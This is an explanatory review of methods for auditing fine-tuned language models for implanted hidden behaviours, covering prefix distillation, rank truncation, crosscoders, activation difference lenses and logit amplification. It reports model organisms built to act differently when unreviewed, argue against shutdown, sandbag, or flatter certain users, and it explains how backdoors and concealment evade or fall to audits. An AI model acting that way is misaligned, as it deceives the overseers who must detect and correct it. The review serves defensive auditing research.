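To implant a preference for owls, researchers ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the instruction "If asked what your favorite animal is, always answer owl." They then trained a second copy, without the instruction, to continue number sequences with the same token probabilities as the first. The training text never mentioned owls, so the preference passed between the models only through slight differences in probability. They stopped training early, when the second copy often named owls when asked its favorite animal but hardly ever mentioned them otherwise.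 Another model learned to prefer Fanta in the same way.

An auditor who receives such a model, and also has its base model, trains the base model to imitate it. The base model's weights stay frozen, and the auditor trains only a short prefix, which the researchers call a cartridge. An attention head normally compares the current token with a "key" for each earlier token and takes in a matching "value". The prefix supplies extra keys and values at every layer, as if invisible text came before the prompt.

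The auditor trains the prefix on 5,000 ordinary instructions to minimize the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, then questions the copy instead of the suspected model.

### Why a worse copy could show more

The theory starts from the logit shift, the change that training made to the score of token y after prompt x:

**Δ(y, x) = log p_suspect(y | x) − log p_base(y | x)**

These shifts form a large table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. Talaei and colleagues treat the table as the sum of two parts:

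**Δ = Δ_bias + Δ_residual**

The bias part makes the same few tokens, such as "owl", more likely on many prompts. The residual is everything else that training changed, and it varies from prompt to prompt.

If φ is the shift that the prefix produces, and all the shifts are small, the training loss is roughly the average over prompts of

**½ Σ p_base(y | x) (Δ(y, x) − φ(y, x))²**

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the prefix can produce only tables of rank k. Such a table is a sum of k patterns, each of which applies one set of token shifts to every prompt, at a strength that varies with the prompt. The lowest loss then comes from copying the k strongest patterns in Δ, after weighting each token by its probability. A bias that repeats across prompts fits into a few strong patterns. A scattered residual would need many weak ones, so a small copy leaves most of it out.

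To measure the effect, Talaei and colleagues add up the shifts on the bias tokens and average them over unrelated prompts. The bias concentration ratio compares this signal in the limited copy with the signal in the suspected model:

**BCR(k) = bias signal in the k strongest patterns / bias signal in the whole shift**

A ratio above 1 means the copy shows more of the bias. This happens only if the omitted part of the residual was lowering the scores of the bias tokens. For example, on unrelated prompts, the bias might raise the logit of "owl" by 2 while the residual lowers it by 1.5.

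| Capacity of the copy | Bias copied | Residual copied | Shift on "owl" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Just enough for the bias | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Larger | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The copy therefore amplifies the bias more as its capacity increases, up to the point where it has just enough capacity to learn the bias. Beyond that point, amplification falls as the copy also learns to hide the bias.

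This explanation assumes that the bias is coherent and low-rank while the masking changes are not. A preference for one drink plausibly fits that assumption. A political slant might appear in different words on every subject, in which case a small copy could drop it along with the rest of the residual. The theory also assumes that training the prefix finds the best rank-k approximation, but a 16-token prefix isn't guaranteed to behave like a rank-16 approximation.

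The researchers checked the assumption on the owl model. The eight strongest patterns contained 86% of the bias signal but only 51% of the total variation in the shift, which is good evidence that the bias was concentrated. This isn't evidence of unmasking, because the eight patterns carried slightly less of the bias than the whole shift did (a ratio of 0.86).

They also tried prefixes of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens and found the predicted rise and fall, with a peak at 16. They describe this as a curve of detection rates, but they plot how often the copy named the preference when asked. The difference matters because the two measures diverged in their other experiments.

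### Owls and Fanta

Two automated auditors searched for the preferences: Petri, which questions a model over many turns, and the investigator agent from AuditBench. Each ran 30 sessions per model, and a session counted as a success only if the auditor named the exact preference. The table also shows results for copies trained with LoRA or by updating all the weights.

| | Suspected model | Prefix copy | LoRA copy | Full copy |
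|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl, found by Petri | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Owl, found by the investigator | 13% | 30% | 6% | 11% |
| Fanta, found by Petri | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Fanta, found by the investigator | 17% | 67% | 20% | 40% |
| Fanta, named when asked about sodas | 50% | 80% | 70% | 74% |

The larger copies learned to prefer Fanta almost as strongly as the prefix copy did, but Petri found the preference in fewer than half of its sessions with them. With 30 sessions, the rise from 33% to 47% is only four sessions and could be due to chance. Talaei and colleagues suggest that the larger copies also learned when not to express the preference.

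Petri's instructions stated that the model had a hidden preference and recommended short, separate questions about its favorites. Two of the five sets of instructions listed animals, drinks and brands as subjects to try. Petri used the same instructions on every model, so the comparison is still fair, but an auditor that didn't know what kind of fault to look for would probably do worse.

### A small prefix or a matching one?

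Small capacity can't be the whole explanation. Talaei and colleagues trained LoRA copies of the Fanta model at nine ranks from 1 to 256. Petri's success rate was 37% at rank 1, the smallest possible, and never exceeded 47% at any rank.

The researchers attribute the prefix's advantage to its similarity to the system prompt they used to implant the bias. Both affect later tokens through their keys and values, so a prefix at least as long as the prompt can reproduce the prompt's effect exactly by using the same keys and values. LoRA has to imitate that effect by changing the model's weights, which may require a much more complicated change.

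This account doesn't fit easily with the theory of dropped residuals, because a prefix that copied the suspected model perfectly would drop nothing and its ratio would be 1. The two could be compatible if the suspected model had only partly learned the preference when its training stopped. A prefix that recovered something like the original instruction would then show the preference more strongly than the suspected model does. The method would be working by reconstructing the prompt, whether or not anything had been masking the bias.

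Further tests show that the prefix doesn't need to match the prompt's wording or length. The researchers implanted both preferences again with prompts that described an owl or Fanta without naming it. Petri's success rate rose from 20% to 100% for owls and from 30% to 100% for Fanta, while the larger copies stayed at about 27%. They also used a 272-token description of an owl, 17 times as long as the prefix, and the rate rose from 27% to 97%. But all of these preferences came from a prompt, so a more informative test would implant the same preference by fine-tuning on text that openly expresses it, and then compare the prefix with LoRA again.

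*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) provides independent evidence that preferences implanted this way are coherent. It studies subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they are unrelated to the trait. The researchers told a model to love a certain animal, had it write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy on them. The instruction shifted the first model's activations mainly along one direction, and training shifted the copy's activations along nearly the same one. Resetting the copy's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the preference.

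However, the copy did not learn the preference for four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen2.5-7B, including rabbits and frogs. For those four, adding the direction to the model's activations never made it name the animal either. Implanting a bias through unrelated data may therefore favor the coherent biases that Distill to Detect needs, which would make these tests easier than detecting hidden biases in general. Talaei and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data, backdoors and direct edits to the weights may spread a bias over many directions and weaken the amplification.

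### Another model and further training

The effect was smaller in absolute terms on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With the prefix, Petri's success rate rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta. When asked about sodas, the prefix copy named Fanta less often than the suspected model did (72% versus 82%), so naming Fanta more often in response to that question doesn't explain why the preference was easier to find.

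The preference also survived unrelated training. Talaei and colleagues trained an owl model further on math problems, which raised its math accuracy from 68.5% to 78.5%. When asked, it still named owls 92% of the time, down from 94%. After this training, Petri found the preference in 28 of 30 sessions with the prefix copy and in about 27% of sessions with the larger copies. Before the math training, Petri had found it in 100% of sessions with the prefix copy, compared with 70% in the main owl experiment, so results can vary a lot between owl models.

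None of the experiments tested a fine-tuned model without an implanted preference, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. It may not be small, since the auditor reported a bias toward nuclear energy that nobody had implanted in roughly a quarter of sessions. Talaei and colleagues therefore look at how often separate sessions agree instead of relying on a single positive result. They also recommend trying several prefix lengths and reporting the strongest result, which gives a false finding more chances to appear.

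### When a copy misses the hidden behavior

Distill to Detect works only if the bias leaves a trace on ordinary prompts. A well-hidden backdoor leaves almost no trace, so a copy trained on those prompts won't learn it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use this failure to detect backdoors. They train a trusted public model to match the suspected model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

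In one test, the suspected model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers compared the models on 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter showed the largest difference, even though its prompts didn't express the obsession that triggers the quote, so an auditor could find the right subject without guessing the trigger. The researchers then trained versions of the backdoored model to keep their activations close to the public model's. With the strongest penalty, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of its triggers.

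The method has clear limits. A few prompt groups were deliberately close to the triggers, and a trigger made of arbitrary characters has no related subjects that could reveal it. When the researchers tested DeepSeek-7B for political censorship, no relevant group reached the top ten.

If a hidden behavior also affects ordinary prompts, the trusted model learns it during matching and the difference disappears. A limited copy should therefore be better for detecting a faint preference that shifts many predictions, while a behavior confined to rare prompts should show up in what the copy fails to learn.

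### Keeping only the strongest weight change

Rank truncation, one of the two methods in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, also keeps a dominant change and discards weaker ones, but it does so directly in the weights. It uses singular value decomposition to write each matrix of the task vector as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. Each pattern responds to one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output. In the following example, a semicolon separates the rows of each matrix:

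**(3 1; 1 3) = (2 2; 2 2) + (1 −1; −1 1)**

The first pattern has strength 4 and the second has strength 2. Given the input (1, 1), the full matrix produces (4, 4), which comes entirely from the first pattern. Given (1, −1), it produces (2, −2), which comes entirely from the second. Truncating to rank 1 keeps only (2 2; 2 2), so the model responds to (1, 1) as before but no longer responds to (1, −1). Truncation could remove the training against confession in the same way, provided the hidden behavior is the stronger pattern.

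Stable rank measures how much one pattern dominates. It is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, here (16 + 4)/16 = 1.25. If both patterns had strength 3, the stable rank would be 2, and there would be no good reason to keep one over the other. In an AuditBench model trained on synthetic documents, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2.

That model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When asked to confess with its full adapter in place, it answered that it sometimes hedged too much. After truncation, it answered that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations.

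Stable rank may also help explain why truncation exposed most of the AuditBench behaviors learned from documents but only a minority of those learned from transcripts. Models trained on transcripts tended to have matrices with higher stable ranks, so the behavior may have been harder to separate from the training that concealed it. Truncation also worked less well for behaviors that depend on the situation than for ones that appear in most conversations.

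The model with 52 trained biases had much higher stable ranks than the AuditBench models, which may be why keeping one pattern per matrix revealed none of its biases. With three patterns, the investigator found a few biases and began to suspect that they all came from training to exploit flaws in a system that scores answers. All these models used LoRA, which limits the rank of a weight change from the start. It is still unknown whether truncation works after ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such limit.

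The success of rank 1 here is consistent with the failure of the rank-1 LoRA copy of the Fanta model. Truncation keeps part of the change that training made, while the LoRA copy had to learn the suspected model's predictions from scratch.

### Limiting what the model can learn

Kane and colleagues limit the suspected model itself. In limited-parameter fine-tuning, they freeze most of its adapter, train it on examples of a suspected behavior, and see how readily it shows that behavior.

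The most controlled test used five versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. One ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, for example, and another argued against being shut down. Ten prompting attacks brought out these behaviors no more often than in matched control models. But after the researchers fine-tuned 5% of the parameters, each model showed its hidden behavior more strongly than its control did. When they trained each model on all five behaviors, four of the models recovered nearly all of their own hidden behavior but not the others. The exception was the model trained to leave tasks unfinished.

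The method also helped with a fault that nobody had implanted. Gemma3-27b-it sometimes expresses distress after several turns of conversation. With 15% to 25% of its parameters trainable, it expressed about as much distress as with all of them trainable, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct did not.

As with the prefix, an intermediate limit works best, but for a different reason. No model learns anything if too few parameters can be trained, and if all of them can, even a model without the behavior can learn it from the examples. In most of the controlled tests, the gap between models with and without the behavior was widest when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change.

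Distill to Detect requires the base model but no examples of the bias, while limited-parameter fine-tuning requires examples and something to compare the result with, such as a similar model or an unrelated behavior. Kane and colleagues haven't measured its error rates or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Finding the directions that changed

None of these methods removes the behavior it exposes. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) looked for internal directions that fine-tuning had changed, then tested whether steering along them could also reduce the behavior.

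A crosscoder learns a shared dictionary from the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version. Each entry has one direction for each model, and a few active entries represent each pair of activations. An entry whose direction is much longer in the fine-tuned model probably reflects something that fine-tuning added. Ordinary crosscoders often miss such entries after narrow fine-tuning because they are trained to reconstruct activations as accurately as possible. They use their few active entries on common features and leave out a small, rare change.

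Kassem and colleagues therefore reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add a second loss. If a and b are the base and fine-tuned activations, it is

**‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base)z‖²**

Here z lists how active the reserved entries are, and the columns of W_ft and W_base are their directions in the two models. The other 20% of the dictionary can't contribute to this loss, so the reserved entries have to account for the change. The training data include each model's replies to ordinary prompts. The researchers run every reply through both models, which makes small differences easier to detect.

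Some of the ten test models had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, one avoided a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. For all ten, at least one of the three entries that differed most between the compared models had the expected effect on behavior. With the best older crosscoder, this was true for six. No entry stood out when the researchers compared two identical models, so the method doesn't simply produce differences where none exist.

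Strengthening an entry could also produce the behavior in the base model. The base model denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450 °F for cakes, but it agreed when the researchers steered it along the direction they had found in a model trained on that false claim.

Removing the behavior was harder than amplifying it. In the models trained on harmful advice, adding the main direction to the base model strongly increased misalignment, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model had a smaller effect. The workshop abstract of *Delta-Crosscoder* describes the mitigation as effective, while the full paper's list of contributions calls it "partial". Kassem and colleagues suggest that the direction mainly amplifies harmful responses and works less well in reverse.

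The preference for cats responded only weakly on unrelated prompts. When the researchers subtracted the direction from the fine-tuned model and asked for its favorite animal, it said it had none. Adding the direction to the base model made it express affection for cats, dogs and elephants, so the direction seems to represent animals in general more than the preference that training implanted.

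## Does amplification reveal the behavior or traces of the training data?

Amplification can reveal either the behavior or traces of the training data, but in the models researchers most often use for testing, much of what it reveals is traces. Comparing a narrowly fine-tuned model with its base model can show the subject and format of the training documents, and even the name of an invented expert in them, whether or not these details affect the model's behavior. The traces make such models easier to audit than models trained on varied data, so the published success rates of auditing methods are probably too high.

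### The activation difference lens

The activation difference lens, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced, looks for changes in a model's activations on text that has nothing to do with its fine-tuning. The researchers ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens. For each of the five positions, they calculated

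**δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − base activation)**

The samples are about different things, so the average mostly keeps changes that the model makes whatever the text is about.

To read the difference δ, the researchers gave the model a prompt in which an arrow links each word to a copy of itself. They replaced the activation at the last token with a multiple of δ, and the model then tended to write whatever word δ most resembled. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these words included "Culinary" and "masterful". Across the models they tested, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

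They also amplified the difference by adding the largest multiple of δ that kept the text coherent to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks. A model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

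The tests covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six had been trained on bad advice, six had been trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. For the false facts, an answer could get a 2 by identifying only the right subject, but it needed specific claims to get a higher grade.

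| What the agent had | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions to the models, no lens results | 39% | 1% |

The lens is therefore much better at finding the subject of the training data than its details. An auditor who learns that a model was trained on cake baking still doesn't know that it recommends an oven temperature of 450 °F.

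An early experiment, which the researchers described in replies to comments on a first version of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, suggests why. They added the activation difference to the base model instead of the fine-tuned one, and the base model began writing "scientific" documents about cake baking, but without the false facts. The difference apparently carried the subject and style of the training documents, while the false claims depended on other changes to the weights.

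### Evidence of overfitting

The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by representing cakes all the time, and training doesn't penalize it for doing so on other text.

To test this, they ran the base and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text. They replaced the part of each fine-tuned activation that lay along δ with the corresponding part of the base model's activation:

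**edited = h_ft − P(h_ft − h_base)**

Here P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖² keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ. The edit made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, but it made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text. The change along δ had therefore helped these two models with their training documents and hurt them on other text, as the overfitting explanation predicts.

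The third model, Gemma, got slightly worse on web text. But replacing its activations along unrelated directions did about as much harm, so that result is little evidence either way. The experiment measured only how well the models predicted text, so it doesn't show whether the edit would also have weakened their belief in the false facts.

Mixing ordinary data into the fine-tuning gives better evidence on that question. The researchers combined 40,000 synthetic documents with up to 80,000 ordinary web documents. Adding just 4,000 web documents weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000, no agent's average grade rose above 2. The Qwen and Gemma models still largely believed the false facts, so a model can lose most of the trace and keep most of what it was trained to believe. The two were harder to separate in the Llama model, where the first 4,000 web documents removed the trace but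 also noticeably weakened the belief.

The narrowness of the data seems to matter more than the type of fine-tuning. The researchers found similar traces when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a LoRA adapter, but ordinary chat training left little or no trace. They also compared some of the fine-tuned chat models with versions from before chat training, so the difference also included everything chat training had changed. The agent still identified the false facts about as well, so the documents on one subject left a clearer trace than all of the chat training.

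### Recovering the training text

Amplifying logits can recover much more detail than the lens does. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called contrastive decoding diffing. It uses the same formula as logit diff amplification and adds the plausibility constraint from contrastive decoding, but it gives the model almost nothing to respond to.

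The researchers leave out the formatting that marks a conversation, so the model writes as if it were continuing a document. It starts from either an empty document or a single word ("The", "In", "A" or "It"). The base model has little basis for predicting what comes next, so even a modest effect of fine-tuning can determine the subject. The researchers generate 50 texts this way. One language model summarizes them, and another grades the summary three times on a five-point scale, where a 4 requires at least two specific facts from the training and a 5 requires at least five.

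The tests covered five sets of false facts in each of four models, all taken from the lens experiments. The average grade was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 combinations, while the lens averaged 2.42 under the same grading. One model had learned false claims about the approval of a drug for ALS, a disease of the nervous system. Its amplified output included the drug's name, a 12–0 committee vote and a 37% reduction in functional decline, all of which were in the training documents. Three of the four averages below 4 came from the largest model, Qwen3-32B. When a different language model wrote the summaries, all 20 combinations averaged at least 4, so the grades also depend on how thorough the summarizer is.

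Some of this content appears without amplification. The table shows average grades for two models at several settings, where strength 0 means ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model.

| Amplification strength | Plausibility constraint | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 3.71 | 1.82 |
| 0 | No | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| 1 (default) | Yes | 4.31 | 3.49 |
| 2 | No | 3.02 | 4.36 |

Gemma's best grade without amplification is close to its grade at the default setting, so the nearly empty prompts must account for much of the method's success on that model. Amplification helps more on Qwen, raising the best grade from 3.13 to 4.36. The constraint also hurts Qwen at low strengths. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that the larger model spreads its probability over more words, so the constraint discards the ones that fine-tuning made more likely.

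The method also worked on models fine-tuned on existing collections of reasoning problems. It reproduced the layout of the questions and made-up words that appeared in them. But each of the four collections also came in a version whose answers included step-by-step reasoning, and for three of these versions the summaries omitted the reasoning. In those cases, the method recovered what the training text looked like but missed a habit that would change how the model answers every question.

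### Dr. Elena Rodriguez

The amplified texts also kept citing an expert who doesn't exist, Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She was a baking researcher in the texts about cakes, an archaeological chemist in those about Roman concrete, and the chair of a neurology committee in those about the ALS drug. Claude had written the training documents and often reused the same name for experts. Brzozowski and colleagues searched the documents for her name and compared the results with 200 amplified texts on each subject.

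| Subject of the false facts | Training documents that name her | Amplified texts that name her |
|---|---|---|
| ALS drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Comments in computer code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

Nobody intended to teach the models about Dr. Rodriguez, and she has no part in the false facts. An auditor who took the most prominent item in the output to be the purpose of the training would conclude that someone had trained these models to promote her. She can still be a useful clue. In six of the 20 summaries, the summarizing model concluded that the training data were synthetic or fictional, often because one person seemed to hold so many incompatible jobs.

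The cake-baking figures are the most striking, since a name found in 1 in 200 documents turned up in half of the amplified texts. The formula can produce jumps like this. Suppose that after the word "Dr.", fine-tuning raises the probability of "Elena" from 0.1% to 5% and leaves the other names in the same proportions. Amplifying at strength 1 then raises it to about 73% because the base model hardly ever used the name, even though the fine-tuned model still uses other names 95% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the name was not overrepresented in the texts on the other four subjects.

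The 0.5% figure may also be too low. A second model revised or expanded the documents that the first one wrote, and Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that the name may have entered at this second stage, where their search would have missed it. They leave the discrepancy unresolved. Kocher and colleagues print two of the cake-baking documents as examples, and one describes a course taught by "Chef Elena Rodriguez", a hint that Brzozowski and colleagues are right. If only 1 in 200 documents named her, the chance of finding her in at least one of two randomly chosen documents would be about 1%, though the examples may not have been chosen at random.

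The cake-baking case is therefore poor evidence that amplification made a rare name a hundred times more common. The other subjects still support the more modest conclusion that how often something appears after amplification is an unreliable guide to how common it was in training. The name appeared in 43% of the documents about Roman concrete but only 13.5% of the amplified texts, while for the Kansas vote the two figures were almost equal. Frequency after amplification is an even less reliable guide to whether something matters to the model's behavior.

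### Counting boosted tokens

For Diff Mining, Kocher and colleagues run the base and fine-tuned models over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web documents. At each of these 30,000 positions, they list the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised the most, then count how often each token appears on the lists.

A weak signal can be very consistent. In a model trained on the cake documents, the logit of "cake" was higher than in the base model at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions. The average increase was 2.94, which makes the word about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit didn't change. At most of these positions, "cake" would still be far too unlikely for the model to write.

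Kocher and colleagues use Diff Mining, which only has to count words, because generating text from amplified logits can boost irrelevant tokens too. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies the odds of "cake" by 19, but its probability in some sentence is still only 1 in a million. Logit diff amplification would need a strength of about 4.7 to raise that probability to one half. At that strength, any irrelevant token whose odds had tripled would become more than 170 times as likely, and the text could turn to nonsense before "cake" appeared.

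The reasoning is sound, but Kocher and colleagues didn't compare their method with amplified generation. Brzozowski and colleagues found that generation can work well at a strength of 1 when the traces are strong. The argument matters more for models whose fine-tuning included a lot of ordinary text, but nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on such models.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the activation difference lens on such models. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every mixture, from cake documents alone to twice as much ordinary text as cake documents, and an agent given its results earned higher grades. However, they tested only one model on one subject, and they used a simpler version of the lens. That version converts δ directly into logits, and it had done worse than the repeated-word prompt in the original experiments.

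A single list of tokens mixes together everything that fine-tuning changed. To separate the changes, Kocher and colleagues arrange the largest logit increases in a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token. They then approximate it by the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers:

**M ≈ WH**

Each row of H is a topic, a group of tokens whose logits tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each topic applies at each position. One experiment used five topics on a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of capitalized fragments such as "ATERIAL" and "PLICATION", which came from headings in the synthetic documents. Of the last two, one contained lower-case word endings and the other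 contained miscellaneous words with the same spacing and capitalization.

So three of the five topics reflected how the text was written rather than what it was about, and none contained the false claims. Separating the topics is still useful because an auditor can recognize the headings and set them aside.

In the model with 52 biases, Diff Mining also brought out tokens related to at least a third of them, while rank truncation had revealed at most three. But a token usually identifies only the subject of a bias. "Kotlin" names a programming language, for example, while the hidden bias was a belief that scoring systems penalize one particular feature of that language. Kocher and colleagues also knew the full list of biases when they matched tokens to them. With 52 biases on so many subjects, general words such as "Tech" and "population" could match one by chance.

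The results also depend on the text used for the comparison. Multilingual text brought out color words, which fit a bias about answers in Spanish, while ordinary English web text did not. Diluting the fine-tuning data with ordinary web text can add another trace, since doing so often raised the logits of pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest this happened because such words are common on the web and chat training had suppressed them.

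### Leaks without amplification

Many model organisms reveal their training without amplification. In perplexity differencing, researchers take about 10,000 three-token snippets of ordinary text and have the fine-tuned model continue each one for up to 100 tokens. They calculate each continuation's perplexity under the fine-tuned model and under a reference model, and rank highest the continuations with low perplexity under the first and high perplexity under the second. An auditor then reads the ranked list.

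Researchers tried this on 76 model organisms with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. For the vast majority, some of the top 100 continuations revealed the behavior. Models with a backdoor often produced their secret phrase without the trigger, and the phrase typically ranked first. On AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviors, an agent that could read the top continuations succeeded 73% of the time, more than with any tool previously tested on the benchmark. It did nearly as well when the reference was an unrelated model, so this audit method may not require the base model.

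Comparing models can expose a behavior as well as the documents that caused it. In models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow bad advice, the top continuations included misaligned statements on subjects that the training data never covered, so the leaks are not all memorized text.

The method failed in a few cases. Some models had learned to sandbag, or do badly on purpose, on certain tests. One of them also had a harmless habit of using double negatives, which its creators had added as a distraction, and its top continuations revealed that habit but not the sandbagging. The counts for the other models come from the best of several settings for each model, and an auditor who didn't already know the behavior would have to read the results from every setting.

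### Are the tests too easy?

These findings cast doubt on success rates measured on narrowly trained models. The agent with the lens identified the subject of 91% of the model organisms, but it failed on false-fact models once half of their training data was ordinary text. A method that does well on models trained without ordinary text mixed in may be detecting a side effect of how researchers built them.

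The problem could also distort comparisons between methods. A method that picks up traces of the training data will outscore one that looks for the behavior itself, but the ranking might reverse on a model without such traces. AuditBench may have this problem, since tools do much better on its document-trained models than on its transcript-trained ones. Perplexity differencing comes close to a perfect score on the document-trained models.

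There are still good reasons to keep using model organisms. Measuring how often an auditing method succeeds requires models whose faults are known, and the faults of ordinary models aren't known in advance. Some real models are also narrowly trained. If someone secretly fine-tuned an open model to promote a product, they might use a few thousand examples about it, and the model would probably leak traces of its training data in the same way. A quick search for those traces would be a sensible first step, although finding none wouldn't show that the model was safe.

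Researchers can also build better model organisms. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the intended behavior. Researchers can use perplexity differencing as a simple test before releasing a model, because a behavior that shows up in continuations of random web text is not well hidden.

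Mixing ordinary text into the training data might change the behavior along with the traces. The mixing experiments used only false facts, and it is unclear whether emergent misalignment and subliminal learning depend partly on the same constant bias toward the training subject. Earlier work on conditional misalignment found that mixing harmless examples into bad data can produce a model that passes standard tests but misbehaves in certain contexts. Such a model would be a harder and more realistic test for an auditor. Researchers could build one by training versions with increasing amounts of ordinary text and measuring the traces and the behavior in each.

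## Do the parts that strengthen a behavior also produce it?

The parts that strengthen a behavior sometimes also produce it, but an experiment that only strengthens a part can't show this. A part is a sufficient cause of a behavior if strengthening it produces the behavior, and a necessary cause if removing it stops the behavior. In GPT-2, strengthening certain vectors made the model much more toxic, but removing them left most of its toxicity in place. In ten chat models, however, strengthening a single direction in one weight matrix increased sycophancy, and weakening it reduced sycophancy.

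### Two paths to the same insult

Suppose a model writes a toxic continuation whenever either of two internal paths, A and B, is active. Of 100 test prompts, 40 activate both paths, 5 activate only A, and 10 activate only B.

| Change to the model | Toxic continuations out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| Path A forced on | 100 |
| Path A removed | 50 |
| Path B removed | 45 |
| Both removed | 0 |

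Forcing path A on makes every continuation toxic, so amplifying it correctly shows that it is a cause. But removing path A prevents only 5 toxic continuations, and removing path B prevents 10. Removing both prevents 55, so a researcher who removes one path at a time could conclude that neither matters much.

### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Each feed-forward layer has a fixed set of "value vectors". For every token, it multiplies each one by an activation that depends on the text and adds up the results:

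**output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …**

In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a simple classifier to find a toxic direction in GPT-2 Medium and selected the value vectors most similar to it. They had the model continue 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and used an automatic classifier to score the first ten tokens of each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1.

When the researchers multiplied the activations of these toxic vectors by 10, the score rose quickly as they included more vectors. Suppressing the vectors lowered it by less than 0.08, from about 0.48. A follow-up, *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), completely removed the 500 most toxic vectors, which lowered the score by 0.08 in GPT-2 and by 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B.

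Part of this asymmetry comes from the size of the changes. Multiplying an activation by 10 adds nine times the vector's usual contribution, while removing the vector subtracts that contribution only once. If toxicity rose in exact proportion to the contribution, amplification would have nine times the effect of removal even if toxicity had no other source. Most of the toxicity remained after complete removal, which is better evidence that it has other sources.

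Duan and colleagues' explanation is that toxicity belongs to a subspace, a small set of directions that many vectors can write to. Suppose the toxic direction is (1, 0), and a layer has the value vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, −0.8). Only the first looks toxic, since the other two are almost 60 degrees away from the toxic direction. But those two add up to (1, 0), so together they can replace the first if it is removed. A harmless-looking vector can also promote swear words when its activation is negative.

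### Removing the whole subspace

The method they propose, GloSS, therefore edits every value vector. It runs 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and finds the directions along which each layer's feed-forward outputs differ most. It converts these directions into tokens, keeps the ones whose top tokens include many words from a list of bad words, and combines them into one subspace. If P projects onto that subspace, the new output matrix of each edited feed-forward layer is

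**W_clean = (I − P)W**

In the example, this turns the three vectors into (0, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8), which can't produce (1, 0) in any combination. The subspaces in the actual models were small, covering 4 of 1,024 dimensions in GPT-2 Medium and 45 of 4,096 in Mistral-7B.

The follow-up tested the method on larger models and compared it with removing a random subspace of the same size. Each cell below gives toxicity, then perplexity.

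| | Original | Toxic subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 / 10.6 | 0.253 / 11.4 | 0.462 / 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 / 9.7 | 0.245 / 11.2 | 0.413 / 12.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 / 9.7 | 0.214 / 10.1 | 0.473 / 10.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.424 / 15.8 | 0.228 / 17.4 | 0.414 / 17.6 |

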